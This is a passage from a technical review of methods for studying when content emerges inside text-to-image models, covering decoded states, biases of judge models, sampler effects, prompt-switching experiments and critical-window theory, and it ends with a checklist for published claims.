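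Even a state that passes all these controls may not contain what the picture shows. Suppose a state holds "desert" and "large animal", and the generator turns this into a camel. Camels will appear with every seed, and shuffled states or the bare word will rarely produce them. These results show that the picture depends on the state, even though the generator supplied the camel. Decoding the state with a second generator would help only if it tends to fill in different details. A probe trained on the states can test whether camels are distinguishable from other large desert animals without generating a picture.

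A decoded picture may also miss content that the state holds, because the generator can't draw it. The controls don't show whether the model uses the content, either. Huang could read an object's colour from image-token states, but pushing the first tokens towards another colour worked no better than a random change.

### Judges and their questions

A judge who sometimes sees things that aren't there makes every property look readable earlier. If $p$ is the true share of pictures that show the property, $m$ the rate at which the judge misses it and $f$ the rate of false positives, the measured share is

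$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

With $p = 0.40$, $m = 0.05$ and $f = 0.20$, the measured share is 0.50, so a layer at which only 40% of pictures are correct would pass a 50% threshold.

Agreement with people gives some idea of these errors, but an overall figure isn't enough. Toker and colleagues' annotators agreed well on whether a picture showed a particular uncommon animal (Cohen's kappa 0.81) but less well on whether it showed the right broad class, such as a mammal (0.60). The intermediate stage in their account of how uncommon animals emerge therefore rests on less reliable answers than the final stage. Agreement probably also varies with depth, because meaningless early pictures and clear late ones are easier to judge than the ambiguous ones in between, which often determine where a curve crosses its threshold. Studies should report agreement for each layer or step.

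The wording of a question can give away the answer. "Is there a dog in the image?" suggests a dog to a judge looking at a brown blur, whereas "What animal is this?" does not. Some questions are also easy to answer without the picture, and giving the judge the question alone will identify them. Asking about things that should be absent, such as a cat in a picture of a dog, measures false positives.

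A test can also mislead when it relies on the same features as the method it evaluates. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes brain reconstructions built from CLIP features. The pictures looked quite different from their targets, but a test that matched them to targets using CLIP features was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pixel correlation, an independent measure, was close to chance. The same problem can arise when researchers optimise a decoded picture with CLIP and then use CLIP to judge it, so a different model or a person should do the judging.

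### The starting noise may already determine the picture

With a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise after the start, the prompt $c$ and the starting noise fix the final image, and so does the latent $z_t$ at every later step. For any property $a$ of the final image, the remaining uncertainty is therefore zero throughout the run:

$$H(a \mid z_t, c) = 0 \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

A decoder that ran the remaining denoising steps would recover every property of the final picture from the first step. Information about the dog's colour is therefore present from the start, and a study can only find when a particular probe first recovers it. If one probe first recovers the colour at step 9, a better probe might do so at step 3.

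The same is true of a text encoder, whose layers can change the form of the information in the prompt but can't add to it. An autoregressive model is different if it samples each token at random, because later tokens can still change the picture.

Some diffusion samplers also add fresh noise at every step, so the latent doesn't yet determine the result. Khilar used such a sampler to measure how much the outcome could still change. He paused 320 images at 12 noise levels and restarted each one 12 times from every level, for 46,080 restarts in total. He counted an image as decided at a noise level if at least 11 of its 12 restarts matched its original outcome, from that level and from every lower one. Whether an image showed a vehicle or an animal was typically decided below a noise level of 2.4, and its exact class below 1.1.

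With a deterministic sampler, all 12 restarts would give the same picture, and every image would count as decided from the beginning. The sampler can affect other timing measurements too. On a toy problem where the perfect denoiser is known, Khilar compared the noise levels at which classes separate during generation with the levels at which they separate in real data with added noise. The levels matched for the stochastic sampler (a ratio of 1.00) but not for the deterministic one (1.36). Both samplers produce the right mix of images at each noise level, but they link the noisy images to the finished ones differently. Anyone publishing timings should therefore name the sampler.

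### Changing the prompt partway through

Interventions avoid the question of when information exists by asking when a change still has an effect. Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, switched prompts during denoising to find out how late a concept can enter the picture:

1. Start with a prompt that leaves the concept out, such as "a realistic photo of a person".
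2. At a chosen step, switch to a prompt that includes it, such as "a realistic photo of an old person".
3. Finish the image and ask a vision-language model whether the person is old.
4. Repeat this for every possible switching step and for 100 seeds.

The share of seeds that show the concept is its insertion success at that step. The researchers tested about 800 descriptions, each combining a concept with a context, on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev.

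Style, time of day, weather, season and colour had to be introduced early in the run. Age and gender could be introduced until around the middle, and accessories such as glasses usually even later. The table shows how much of the run could pass before the success rate for accessories fell to each level.

| Model | Success falls to 70% | Success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42% of the run | 54% |
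| SDXL | 47% | 59% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 47% |

For physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5, success fell to 50% after only 31% of the run. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev generally stopped taking up new concepts earlier and more abruptly than the other models, though part of this difference may come from how the samplers space their noise levels.

The scene also affected how late a concept could be added. A baby could be added later to a playground scene than to a bus stop scene, and hospital scrubs later to a hospital than to a street. Unusual combinations thus seem to need the prompt's influence earlier. This is relevant to rare combinations like the hairy frog, although the experiment varied how well a concept fitted its scene, not how often it appeared in training data.

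Görgün and colleagues describe concepts that can no longer be added to an image as "locked in", a term that is easy to misread. If a horse can't be added to a living room after step 10, the result shows that the room had become too settled to accommodate one. No horse had formed by then, because the original prompt didn't mention one. In an ordinary run for "a horse in a living room", a recognisable horse might appear before or after step 10.

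The reverse experiment supports this caution. When the researchers started with the concept in the prompt and later removed it, removal stopped working considerably earlier than insertion had. There is therefore a period when removing "old" from the prompt no longer stops the person from looking old, but adding it can still make them look old. No single step in that period is when the model determines age. Removal is also a weaker change than insertion, since "a person" doesn't contradict "old". Switching from "old" to "young" would be a fairer test of removal.

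Several design choices affect the numbers. If the starting prompt already produced the concept, as "a landscape" often produces mountains, the researchers discarded that seed. If too few seeds remained, they also steered the starting image away from the concept. These steps prevent false successes but favour seeds where the concept is harder to produce, so the measured windows may close earlier than they would for typical seeds. Concepts that never reached 70% success have no 70% time, so those averages exclude the hardest cases.

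The method seems robust in other ways. Four vision-language models gave similar curves for animals in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and so did five wordings of the starting prompt in each of three categories. But agreement between models doesn't rule out shared errors, so a comparison with human answers would still be useful.

The method of intervention can also change the order. Görgün and colleagues had to introduce style early when they changed the prompt, but Tinaz and colleagues changed style most reliably in the middle of the run, by adding features to the hidden states. A new prompt acts through the model's usual route, which may no longer have much effect by the middle of the run, while an added feature bypasses part of that route. A finding that style can no longer change therefore applies only to the kind and strength of intervention tested.

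### Why features may settle in short intervals

The theory of critical windows explains why a feature might settle within a short part of the run. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, consider adding noise to a finished picture and denoising it again. After a little noise, a brown cat comes back as a brown cat. With more noise, it comes back as a cat of any colour, and with still more, it may come back as a dog. The test works even with a deterministic sampler, because the added noise is different each time.

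They prove this pattern for data that form separate clusters. In their noising process, the distance $d$ between the centres of two clusters shrinks to $d\,e^{-t}$ after time $t$, while the noise approaches a spread of about 1. The clusters blend together when these are roughly equal, which gives

$$t \approx \ln d.$$

Suppose brown and white cats are 10 units apart, and cats and dogs are 40 apart. Coat colours blend at about $t = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$ and species at about $\ln 40 \approx 3.7$. Noise between these levels erases the colour but preserves the species. Generation runs from high noise to low, so it settles the species before the colour.

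*Blink of an eye* (2025) extends the theory to autoregressive models. For a diffusion model choosing between two equally spread clusters, it shows that the width of the window depends on how much error one tolerates when calling the choice settled, but not on the number of dimensions in the data. So even the theory needs an error threshold.

If real images behave similarly, features that change most of a picture should settle before features that change a small part, which would explain why seasons have to enter earlier than glasses. Khilar found some support for this idea in his small pictures. A simple model using only each class's average image and the variation in its pixels predicted fairly well when a classifier would start to separate two classes (a correlation of 0.89). The order in which features settle may therefore depend largely on how different the pictures look, rather than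 on any reasoning from general to specific.

The proofs assume a perfect denoiser and neatly clustered data, and it is hard to tell from prompt switching whether windows in real models are short. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, success with accessories fell from 70% to 50% over 12% of the run, but each curve averages 100 seeds. The average would decline gradually even if switching stopped producing glasses at one exact step for each seed, as long as that step varied between seeds. Single seeds wouldn't settle the question either, because the judge answers only yes or no, which can change abruptly even when the picture changes slowly. A graded measure, such as a person's estimated age, could show how suddenly the effect of a switch disappears for a single seed.

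### A checklist for published claims

| Question | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Which reader, threshold and sampler does the result depend on? | Comparing layers or steps from different measurements |
| Did the researchers drop prompts or seeds, and does the curve use new seeds? | A rise that comes from selection |
| How often do the bare word and shuffled states give the same content? | Content that the generator fills in |
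| Does the score fall when the labels are swapped? | Pictures that ignore the context |
| Do judges agree with people where the curve crosses the threshold? | A result that is too early because the judge is lenient |
| Can the judge answer without the picture? | Questions that give the answer away |
| Did changing the state or the prompt change the picture? | Readable information that the model doesn't use |
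| Did the intervention add the concept, remove it or replace it? | Mistaking the end of an editing window for the moment a concept forms |
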